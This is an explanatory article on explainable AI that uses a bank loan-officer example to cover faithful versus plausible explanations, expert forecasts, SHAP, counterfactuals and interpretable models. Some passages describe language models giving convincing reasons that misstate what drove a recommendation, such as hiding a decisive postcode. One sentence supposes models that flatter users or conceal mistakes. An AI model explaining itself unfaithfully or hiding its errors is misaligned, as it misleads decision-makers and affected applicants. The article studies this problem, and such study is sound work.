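# AI systems that explain their recommendations: forecasts, standards of adequacy and effects on human judgement

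## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a recommendation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many of these outputs are recommendations, such as a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm, a shortlist for a recruiter, or a credit decision for a bank employee to sign. An explanation answers the question of why a system recommended this rather than something else. The contrast with an alternative comes from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, and that they rarely expect a complete list of causes, only the one or two that matter.

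Take a loan officer at a bank. A scoring system gives an application 20 points where the bank requires 50, and it recommends refusal because of low income and missed payments. The officer can follow the recommendation or overrule it, and wants to know more before choosing. Any of these four statements might appear on the screen:

- The system started from 70 points and took off 30 for the applicant's income and 20 for the missed payments.
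- Refusal is a good decision, because people with this income and this payment record often fail to repay.
- Over all applications, income carries about half of the weight in the score.
- The system's past recommendations turned out right nine times in ten.

Only the subtraction answers the officer's question. It also shows that the deduction for income was decisive. Without that deduction, the application would have reached 50 and passed, whereas a clean payment record would have raised the score only to 40. The missed payments lowered the score, but they do not by themselves explain the refusal.

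The argument that refusal is a good decision is a justification. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define a justification as a reason why the user should accept a decision, which need not be connected to how the system reached it. A colleague who had read the file but never seen the system could write one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that a justification is still what people need in consumer credit. He compares the bank to a judge, who owes the parties the facts, the legal provisions and a chain of argument, but not an account of how their neurons fired. He thinks a bank should owe its customers something similar. The comparison works well for the applicant, who wants grounds to contest the decision, but less well for the officer. If the system had misread the applicant's income and scored the wrong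 figure, a general argument about poor payers would read the same, and the officer would have no hint of the error.

Researchers call an explanation *global* if it describes how a system works in general and *local* if it accounts for a single output. The two can differ, as in one of Górski's examples, where a model gives income half of the weight overall but credit history decides a particular case. With a very simple system, an officer could calculate the local explanation from the global one. With most systems, the global explanation provides background but doesn't explain why this applicant was refused.

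The track record contains nothing about this applicant, so it cannot explain the recommendation. It may still be the most useful of the four statements to someone deciding whether to follow the system, which suggests that explaining a recommendation is different from helping a person act on it.

Some philosophers define explanation more broadly. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a theory by Achinstein on which explaining is an act of communication, and anything that meets the recipient's request counts as an explanation. Suppose a network outputs a similarity score for two pictures and nobody can follow how it got there. Showing the user both pictures would be explanation enough, since the user can check the score by eye. All four statements to the loan officer could qualify on this view. But so could a satisfying text that misdescribes the system, which is what one most wants to exclude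 when a recommendation has consequences.

### From printed rules to learned networks

Early AI systems had an advantage in explaining their recommendations. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for severe infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, the program recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried, and whether the rule succeeded. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program then printed the rule it was working on, in English: three facts about the organism were already established, and if the infection had begun outside the hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the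 program's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to a certain family of bacteria. The doctor could type HOW to see the rule behind any of the established facts, or a reminder that the doctor had entered the fact earlier.

MYCIN could list the rules it had applied, but not the reasons for them. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes discovering this when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but that reason appeared nowhere in the program. In the terms of the loan case, MYCIN had the equivalent of the subtraction but not of the argument that refusal is right. Clancey also noticed that when he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't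 either.

Developers train a neural network with a procedure that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs fit a body of examples, instead of writing rules for it. The network then passes each input through many layers of calculation that mix the inputs together, so it contains no explicit rule, such as "subtract 20 points for missed payments", that could be shown as an explanation. Rosenfeld and Richardson contrast small decision trees, which a person can read from top to bottom, with deep neural networks, which nobody can understand without a separate tool. Banks have often kept to readable models, and Górski cites surveys in which they preferred simpler models that were accurate enough.

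How a recommendation can be explained depends on the kind of system the officer uses. A scoring model turns a fixed list of inputs into a number and writes no text, so the explanation has to come from the model's structure, if that is simple, or from an added method. A language model can read the whole application as text and write a recommendation with stated reasons before or after it. The intermediate text it writes before its final answer is called the chain of thought. Like MYCIN, a language model produces reasons that people can read. But MYCIN printed the rule it had run, while a language model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match what produced the recommendation.

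An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might fetch the applicant's bank statements, query a credit agency, compute the score and draft the letter of refusal. By the time the officer sees a recommendation, the agent has chosen which accounts to look at and which discrepancies to ignore. The officer could ask "why this rather than that?" about each of those choices.

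### Faithful and plausible explanations

The reasons an AI system gives for a recommendation can differ from the process that produced it. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the system's output, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, objected that many researchers conflated the two qualities, and showed that either can occur without the other.

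Suppose that the applicant's score was low mainly because of their postcode, but the screen lists low income and missed payments as the reasons. The officer checks the file and confirms both, which are ordinary grounds for refusing a loan. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and an officer who would have objected to the use of postcodes doesn't learn that the postcode mattered. Suppose instead that the screen correctly attributes most of the lost points to a blank field for the employer's telephone number. The officer will probably take this for a software fault. The explanation is faithful but implausible, and it is very useful to the bank because it exposes a defect in the model.

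Doctors might well wonder why the program MYCIN asked one question before another. Clancey found that the reason was often the order in which its builders had typed in the rules. That explanation is faithful to how the program worked, but no doctor would accept it as a medical reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argued that people cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. A bank that asks its officers whether explanations seem sensible is therefore measuring plausibility, not faithfulness.

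They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves things out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the two diverge. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they cannot observe a model's decision process directly and rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, whose verdicts can change with the task and the model. A further worry is that language models are biased towards plausible explanations, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes to how developers train them. The paper adds that most evaluations of the models' own explanations also test for plausibility.

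### Who asks, and who relies on the answer

At least three people may want to know why the system recommended refusal. The loan officer is the decision-maker, who receives the recommendation and chooses whether to follow it. The applicant is the affected person, about whom the officer decides. The developer built the system and has to keep it working. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, works through a similar loan case. The loan officer wants to check whether a recommendation to approve "Alice" is sound, and is shown similar earlier applicants whose loans the bank approved. "Bob", whose application failed, wants to know which few things he could change to succeed next time. A developer may want to see where the model is more and less confident in order to improve it.

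These wishes call for different explanations. Górski observes that a reason helps an applicant only if they can act on it. Many applicants can cancel a credit card, for example, but they can't change their age. The officer doesn't need that kind of advice. The developer is looking for patterns across thousands of cases. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a fictional data scientist, Jane, who has to find out whether her loan model relies so heavily on salary that it misses other important factors.

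In practice, developers have tended to put their own needs before those of users. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed or interviewed 59 people who build AI systems and found that they focused mainly on accuracy and debugging, and much less on helping users or affected people understand a decision. The sample is small, and only 19 respondents finished the whole questionnaire. But the researchers sought out builders with experience of transparency work, so the average developer probably gives such explanation even less thought.

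The decision-maker has to judge when to follow the system. Overreliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, as when a loan officer refuses someone who would have repaid. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that is right, as when the officer overrules the system and grants a loan to someone who then defaults. Appropriate reliance means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which described the misuse and disuse of automation, and notes that people usually overrely without intending to. For agents, *Show me the evidence* (2026) widens the definition of overreliance to include delegating a decision to an AI system when delegation is inappropriate. An officer who lets an agent send refusals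 unread may therefore be overrelying on it even if every refusal is correct.

Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude they hold. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, insist on the difference because each can occur without the other; an officer may distrust the system and follow it anyway because the bank's rules leave little choice. Nor does a good result prove appropriate reliance. If the system is right nine times in ten, an officer who accepts everything will be right nine times in ten too, and yet, as Raees and Papangelis would describe it, is merely complying. Appropriate reliance in their sense requires telling the good recommendations from the bad ones and acting on the difference. In lending that is hard even to check afterwards, since the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. (How researchers turn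 these definitions into formulas is a matter for later.)

People who promise explainable AI often combine three claims: that a system can give reasons for its recommendation, that these reasons are the ones that produced it, and that they help the decision-maker decide better. Each claim needs its own evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that marks the supposedly important words in a text. It marks random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these markings than without them, because marked punctuation reveals an error, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Conversely, a complete and accurate printout of a network's weights would be faithful but wouldn't help a loan officer reach a decision.

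## What have researchers predicted about explanations, and how have the predictions fared?

Many forecasts about explainable AI leave open what "explain" means. It could mean giving reasons, giving the true reasons, or helping someone decide, so a forecast can come true in one sense and fail in another. One question in an October 2023 survey of AI researchers mostly avoids this ambiguity because it was about true reasons and specified a year.

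### The question about 2028

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It asked some of them whether, with "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028", it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons" why a system made a particular choice. AI Impacts explained that it meant a system that "correctly explains its internal decision-making process" in terms people can understand, whether or not the choice itself is correct. Under this definition, a system that wrongly refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and tells the loan officer that this was the reason, has explained itself successfully.

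According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 912 people answered this question. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Answer | Probability it stood for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 5% |

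About three in five respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. The average probability across all respondents was about 36%, using the midpoint of each range. The exact average depends on where the individual estimates lay within the ranges, but it must fall between roughly 25% and 47%.

Some accounts of the survey make the respondents sound gloomier than this. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a trade press report, states that only 5% believed leading models would truthfully explain their reasoning by 2028. That was the share who were nearly certain of it. Another 15% thought it likely, and a fifth gave it even odds. (The results page at AI Impacts contains a slip in the other direction. It lists 5% for "very unlikely", which would make the five shares add up to only 80%.)

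Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that small changes in wording greatly changed the answers to other questions. One such question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who had to name the year for a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the 2028 question, so the effect of wording on that result is unknown. Low participation may also have affected the results, since only 15% of the people contacted took part, though the researchers checked for signs of this and found no large effect.

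The answers are better evidence of what the field believed in late 2023 than of what will happen in 2028. Chatbots could already write fluent reasons for almost anything, but most of the researchers who answered did not expect true reasons within five years.

### Longer horizons and later surveys

In the same survey, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems would have various traits by 2043. For the trait "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", the median answer was "even chance", or 40–60%, compared with "unlikely" for 2028.

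The two questions differ in more than their dates, so their medians don't trace a single curve of slow progress. One unusually transparent system would satisfy the 2043 question, whereas the 2028 question is about typical systems. The 2028 question also requires an account of the internal process, while an accurate explanation of an action might only need to cover what the system did and what it was trying to achieve. The 2043 question is stricter in one respect, because it requires trust, and people can hardly trust explanations that nobody has tested, even if they are right.

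On balance, the 2043 question looks easier to satisfy, and it allows fifteen more years. An even chance is therefore a rather pessimistic answer. Many respondents seem to have doubted that time and general progress in AI would solve the problem.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It is unclear whether this round repeated the 2028 question. A detailed account by Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, covers the respondents' views on human-level AI, catastrophic risks, misinformation and the best pace of development, but does not mention explanation.

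Forecasts on other questions did change. The year in which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Faster progress doesn't necessarily bring better explanations, because a more capable system may describe its own reasoning more accurately but may also reason in ways that are harder to put into words. Portfolio.hu also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its respondents. This matters here because those researchers have the best access to the inside of the largest models.

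### What research programmes set out to achieve

Researchers had set goals for explanation well before the survey. In *Explainable AI*, Davey (2017) interviewed the computer scientist Dan Weld, who wanted people to be able to question a machine as a teacher questions a student, going into detail where necessary. They could then find mistakes in the machine's reasoning, understand their causes and correct them. Weld was especially concerned about high-confidence errors. A classifier trained only on brown and black dogs may label a white dog "not a dog" with high confidence, and because its confidence is high, it will not flag the case for human help.

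Weld gave no date, so his hopes cannot count as a failed prediction. Part of what he described is now possible, since anyone can ask a language model why it recommended something and then ask follow-up questions. But he wanted the conversation to expose errors, which it can do only if the answers are true. An example in the article shows how easily an explanation can be sensible but untrue. One research group trained a network to recognise birds and also to write captions. When asked why a picture showed a toucan, it could point to the huge, colourful bill. But a network that had learned to write good captions might mention the bill even if it had recognised the bird by the forest behind it.

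The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for experiments with users as part of its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and to enable users to understand such systems, trust them appropriately and manage them. In 2021 its managers reported that users preferred recommendations with explanations to those without. Improving users' performance was harder, because the task had to be difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting the explanation could itself get in the way. The programme produced many methods but met its aim of helping people decide only under certain conditions.

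The *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a twenty-year research plan from the US Computing Research Association, sets goals for 2040, with milestones at five, ten and fifteen years. By the first milestone, around 2025, AI systems were to generate concise, understandable explanations of machine learning algorithms, summarise specific reasons for their independent actions, and explain their recommendations.

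Whether this happened depends on the meaning of "explain". Language models do produce concise reasons for recommendations and actions, so the field reached the milestone on time if those reasons need not be faithful. About a year before the deadline, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that researchers could not give human-understandable accounts of how general-purpose AI systems reach their outputs. The finding is now old, and later work on stated reasons needs to be examined separately, but it shows that a system can meet the wording of the milestone without anyone knowing whether its explanations are true.

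The ten-year milestone, due around 2030, is for systems to analyse their decisions by confidence, uncertainty and risk and to compare the alternatives, which would help decision-makers a good deal. But the milestone also includes a measurable rise in people's trust in AI systems as a result of these explanations, and more trust is an improvement only if the systems deserve it. The roadmap mentions research in which the length of an explanation alone affected whether people believed an AI system, so a developer might meet this part of the target by making explanations longer. Elsewhere the roadmap calls for "appropriate" levels of trust, which would have been a better milestone.

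In one of the roadmap's imagined scenes for 2040, a team of materials scientists works with an AI system that proposes experiments and gives its reasons. A team member notices that the system is relying on a weak causal relationship and suggests that the system ignore it, and the next experiment succeeds. To be useful here, the explanation has to be faithful, since a merely plausible one would have hidden the weak relationship. It also has to reach somebody who knows enough chemistry or physics to object. Under the roadmap's broader fifteen-year milestone, an untrained person should be able to understand a new system from explanations of how it operates.

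Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set a much nearer target in April 2025. In an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. The deadline has not yet passed. When it does, it will be difficult to judge whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody can count the problems a method misses.

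Meeting Amodei's target would not answer the 2028 survey question either, because the target concerns what developers can find out about a model, while the question concerns what users can find out about a single choice. Anthropic's researchers might discover that a model tends to flatter its users or conceal its mistakes, and correct the fault before release, while a loan officer using the model still had no way to learn why it refused a particular applicant.

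The table sorts these forecasts and targets by the claim they concern.

| Forecast or target | Due | Claim it concerns | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA: systems explain recommendations and actions | about 2025 | Giving reasons; unclear whether they must be true | Met on the generous reading |
| Davey's interview with Weld: people question systems to find their mistakes | no date | True reasons that help people | Conversation possible; truth of the answers in doubt |
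| DARPA: users understand, trust and manage systems appropriately | 2021 | Helping people decide | Met under some conditions |
| Amodei: interpretability detects most model problems | 2027 | True reasons, for developers | Open |
| Grace and colleagues: users can know the true reasons | 2028 | True reasons, for users | Open |
| CRA: explanations raise trust measurably | about 2030 | None of the three | Open |
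| CRA: untrained people understand a new system | about 2035 | True reasons that people can understand | Open |
| Grace and colleagues: some systems explain their actions accurately | 2043 | True reasons | Open |

Researchers have most clearly reached the target that a system can meet by producing readable reasons. This is consistent with the survey, whose respondents had seen language models become fluent and still considered true explanations a separate and harder problem.

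### How the 2028 question could be settled

Grace and colleagues asked for opinions but did not specify a test. Someone later copied their question word for word into an online poll, *For typical SOTA AI systems in 2028, will it be possible*, which has no closing date and no rule for deciding the answer. Settling the question would require defining its terms by what people can observe.

Suppose that in 2028 a bank uses one of the leading language models to assess loan applications. The model recommends refusing an applicant and, when the loan officer asks why, cites low income and missed payments. An evaluator could resubmit the application with only the postcode changed. If the refusal became an approval, and the same happened with many other applications whose explanations never mentioned the postcode, the model would be leaving out a decisive reason. The evaluator should also change the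 income and payment record to see whether the reasons the model gave affect its recommendation.

Tests of this kind show which inputs a recommendation depended on. The survey question also concerns the system's internal decision-making process. If the model claimed to have weighed the applicant's income against the size of the loan, the evaluator would want evidence from inside the network that it had done something like that, and not simply matched the application to a familiar type of refusal. Researchers have only indirect ways to check this.

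A "no" would therefore be easier to establish than a "yes". If the leading systems of 2028 regularly left out reasons that changed their choices, their users could not rely on them for the true reasons. To establish a "yes", evaluators would have to search for hidden reasons across many kinds of choice and keep failing to find them, because a model might explain loan decisions well and medical recommendations badly. Even then, a critic could ask whether the tests were good enough.

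People must also be able to understand the explanation. Evaluators could test this by showing it to ordinary users and asking them to predict what the system would recommend if a detail of the case changed. Users who understood the reasons should predict better than users who saw only the recommendation.

The word "know" raises another difficulty. If nine explanations in ten are true but users cannot tell which one is false, it is unclear whether they know the true reasons in the other nine cases. A commenter on the online poll would say they do not, because they would also need techniques for independently checking the explanations against the network itself. In the commenter's view, people who take the system's word for it have built a machine that understands itself but that they do not understand. The survey's definition requires only that the system explain itself correctly, so nine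 in ten might be good enough.

The survey also sets no limit on how often an explanation may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task would help here, since an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations may be unacceptable in lending. Whoever judges the question should choose the systems, the kinds of choice and the acceptable error rate before running any tests, so that optimists and pessimists can't each pick a threshold that supports their view after seeing the results.

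The words "typical" and "users" rule out some apparent successes. If one company sold a model that explained itself faithfully but its larger competitors didn't, typical systems would still fall short. They would also fall short if developers could recover a model's reasons in the laboratory but gave users only a loose summary.

Neither a "yes" nor a "no" would show whether the respondents as a group had judged well. Someone who chose "unlikely" may have put the chance at one in three, and such events happen quite often. A "yes" would be strong evidence of poor judgement only for the quarter who put the chance below one in ten, and a "no" only for the few who put it above nine in ten.

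## How do systems produce explanations?

The points table in the loan example needed no separate explanation, because the officer could read off what each fault had cost the applicant. Suppose the bank now replaces the table with a neural network. The network still scores every application, and the bank still requires 50 points, but what an applicant loses for one fault now depends on the other. The bank's developers find this out by changing the inputs and running the network again:

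| | Average income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 60 | 50 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 20 |

The average applicant, with an average income and no missed payments, scores 60. Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and missed payments alone lower it by 20, but both together lower it by 40. The extra 10 points come from the combination, and it isn't obvious which of the two factors to attribute them to.

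Developers can explain a finished model like this one by comparing its outputs for different inputs, without knowing what happens inside it. Researchers use the term *post hoc* for methods that explain a finished model.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. One way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several earlier methods together on this basis and called the result SHAP.

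Let $v(S)$ be the score when the inputs in the set $S$ have the applicant's own values and all the others have average values. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket contains the change in the score when input $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In other words, the calculation starts from the average applicant, fills in the real applicant's details one at a time, and averages the effect of each detail over every order.

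Two inputs can come in two orders, so each fraction is 1/2:

- With income first, the score falls from 60 to 50 for the low income and then from 50 to 20 for the missed payments.
- With missed payments first, it falls from 60 to 40 for the missed payments and then from 40 to 20 for the low income.

Low income therefore gets −15, the average of −10 and −20. Missed payments get −25, the average of −30 and −20. The shares add up to −40, the full drop from 60 to 20. The method has split the 10 points for the combination equally between the two faults.

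Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of dividing the output among the inputs that satisfies three reasonable requirements. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof assumes that "absent" has already been defined. Most models can't accept a blank, so the software has to fill the gap, for example with values from other applicants. It often treats the inputs as independent when it does this, so it may run the network on implausible applicants, such as a retired person of 23.

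Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because an application with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of them. In practice, software estimates the shares from a sample of these sets. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights in the sum serve as the attribution. Lundberg and Lee worked out how much each copy must count for this procedure to yield Shapley values, but LIME's usual settings do not yield them.

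### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by a decision. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

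The task is to find the smallest change that flips the output. Wachter and colleagues write it as

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where $x$ is the original application, $x'$ an altered version, $f(x')$ the score of the altered version, and $y'$ the score one wants to reach. The squared term measures how far the altered application is from that score, and $d$ measures how much it differs from the original. The search begins with a small $\lambda$ and raises it step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until it arrives at an application that comes close enough to the target with as little alteration as possible. Developers can use the same software that trained the network. In training, the data stay fixed while the weights change, whereas here the weights stay fixed while the data change.

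In the loan case, there are only two single changes to try. An average income would raise the score to 40, but the system would still recommend refusal. Without the missed payments, the score would be 50 and the system would recommend approval. Changing both would also lead to approval, but one change is enough. The officer therefore learns that the system would have recommended approval if the applicant had not missed any payments.

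An officer who had seen only the attribution would probably have concluded the opposite. If missed payments account for −25, removing them should raise the score from 20 to 45, five points short of approval. Removing them actually raises it to 50. The attribution correctly divides the 40 lost points, but it includes half of the penalty for the combination in income's share, and that half also disappears when the missed payments are removed.

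The counterfactual also omits something, because it doesn't mention income. If the applicant claims that the missed payments were the bank's mistake, the counterfactual is exactly what the officer needs. But if the officer suspects an error in the income figure, the attribution is more useful, because it shows that income lowered the score considerably.

Attributions explain a model's scores, not the recommendations based on them. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) note that a lender may approve a risky applicant at a high enough interest rate, so an input can have a large effect on the predicted risk and none on the decision. In another of their examples, an attribution shows that income and loan amount mattered most in a refusal, but the applicant still can't tell whether changing one would be enough, whether both must change,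 or whether even that would fail. They don't fault attribution methods for this, since the methods weren't designed to explain decisions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that flips the decision when all of them change but not when only some do. "Low income and missed payments" doesn't meet this definition in the loan case, because changing the missed payments alone would reverse the refusal.

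Which change is smallest depends on how one measures change. It isn't obvious whether £5,000 of extra income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people and adding up the results. They tried several measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. Under the simplest measure, the smallest change that would give this student an average prediction raised the grade average to 8.4, far outside the normal range. Under the measure they recommend, the grade average stayed the same and the test score rose to 34.9.

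For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which an output depends, so one that doesn't mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, the counterfactual about missed payments doesn't show whether the applicant's postcode also lowered the score. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals, not only the nearest, partly because the nearest may involve something that a person can't change.

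### Example-based explanations

Example-based explanations consist of comparable cases from the data for which the model gives similar results (Haag, 2026, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*). The loan officer might see three earlier applicants whom the network also scored at about 20. A common way of choosing such cases is to look for the closest ones in the training data, as the computer scientist Regina Barzilay mentioned in a 2018 article in *Communications of the ACM*. Across the experiments that Haag pooled, the type of explanation alone made no significant difference to how well people performed.

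Officers are used to comparing files, and they may notice a difference that the network has no data on, such as a new job that starts next month. But they can't tell from the examples which shared characteristics mattered. If all three earlier applicants had low incomes, missed payments and the same postcode, the postcode may or may not have had any effect. The choice of examples also depends on a measure of similarity, just as counterfactuals depend on a measure of change, and two applicants who seem alike to the officer may be represented very differently in the network. If the screen adds that all three earlier applicants defaulted, the officer also has a justification for refusal, but it would be just as persuasive if the network had ignored everything the four applicants had in common.

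Some networks produce their output by comparing new cases with examples from their training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a bird-recognition network that she helped to develop. During training, the network selects parts of pictures as prototypes, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble the prototypes, and classifies the bird by a weighted sum of the resemblances. A user who sees the prototypes and their weights therefore sees the actual basis of the output, not examples selected afterwards. According to Rudin, such networks are harder to train than the ordinary networks she and her colleagues derived them from, but have been about as accurate.

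### Models simple enough to read

An officer with the table of four scores wouldn't need an attribution or a counterfactual, because the officer could work out both from the table. The table also shows the penalty for the combination, which the attribution doesn't show. The table for a network with dozens of inputs would be impossibly large, but some other kinds of model remain readable at a realistic size.

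Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main argument is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. A user who knows that an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases doesn't know whether the present case is among the other 10%.

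An explanation can also match a system's outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Similarly, a simple model that imitates the bank's network might use an applicant's postcode when the network had used income.

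Her argument applies most directly to explanations that imitate a model. Shapley values match the applicant's score exactly if the software calculates them in full. But the officer who expected 45 points and would have found 50 had much the same problem, because the sum holds only as long as nothing changes. It is less clear whether this rules out such explanations altogether. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its task, and an officer who wants to know which documents to check first can tolerate more error than a court can.

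Rudin's other claim is that readable models often cost nothing in accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, it predicted about as well as a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules look like a rule of thumb, but a program found them by searching for the list $f$ with the lowest value of

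$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the program adds another rule only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point.

There is similar evidence from lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. She proposes, as a theory to be tested, that a limited set of data usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. Most of her examples come from her own projects, so they show that good readable models can exist but not how often they do.

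David Gunning, who managed DARPA's explainable AI programme, however, told Communications of the ACM that he saw an "inherent trade-off" between explanation and performance. Barzilay said in the same article that the loss in experiments so far was minimal. Rudin makes her claim mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as the fields of a loan application. She also concedes that readable models take more effort. Finding the best one is a hard computational problem, someone has to know the subject well enough to define "readable" for it, and many organisations don't employ anyone who can do this.

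A more serious difficulty is that readable models are less flexible. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a bank may be unable to replace its system with a readable model if the system combines several models. And if the bank wants software that reads letters and bank statements, it needs something like a language model, for which no readable design is known. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge this in *Position* (2026). They still prefer readable models where feasible, but write that for language models, post hoc methods are often the only ones available.

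### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible continuation is, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model produces both its recommendation and its stated reasons in this way.

Suppose the model has read the application and written "refuse", and the officer then asks why. The model now continues a text that contains the application, the refusal and the question. Low income and missed payments are the usual reasons in texts of this kind, so they are a likely continuation regardless of what led to the refusal. The model can still draw on its earlier calculations, and its answer may well be correct, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that. If someone changed "refuse" to "approve" in the text before the officer asked, the model might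 give good reasons for approval.

People, too, can give reasons that don't explain how they reached a judgement. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Communications of the ACM that someone who recognises a cat may cite its pointy ears and its tail, but that this doesn't explain the recognition. He said that producing such an account is "a different task".

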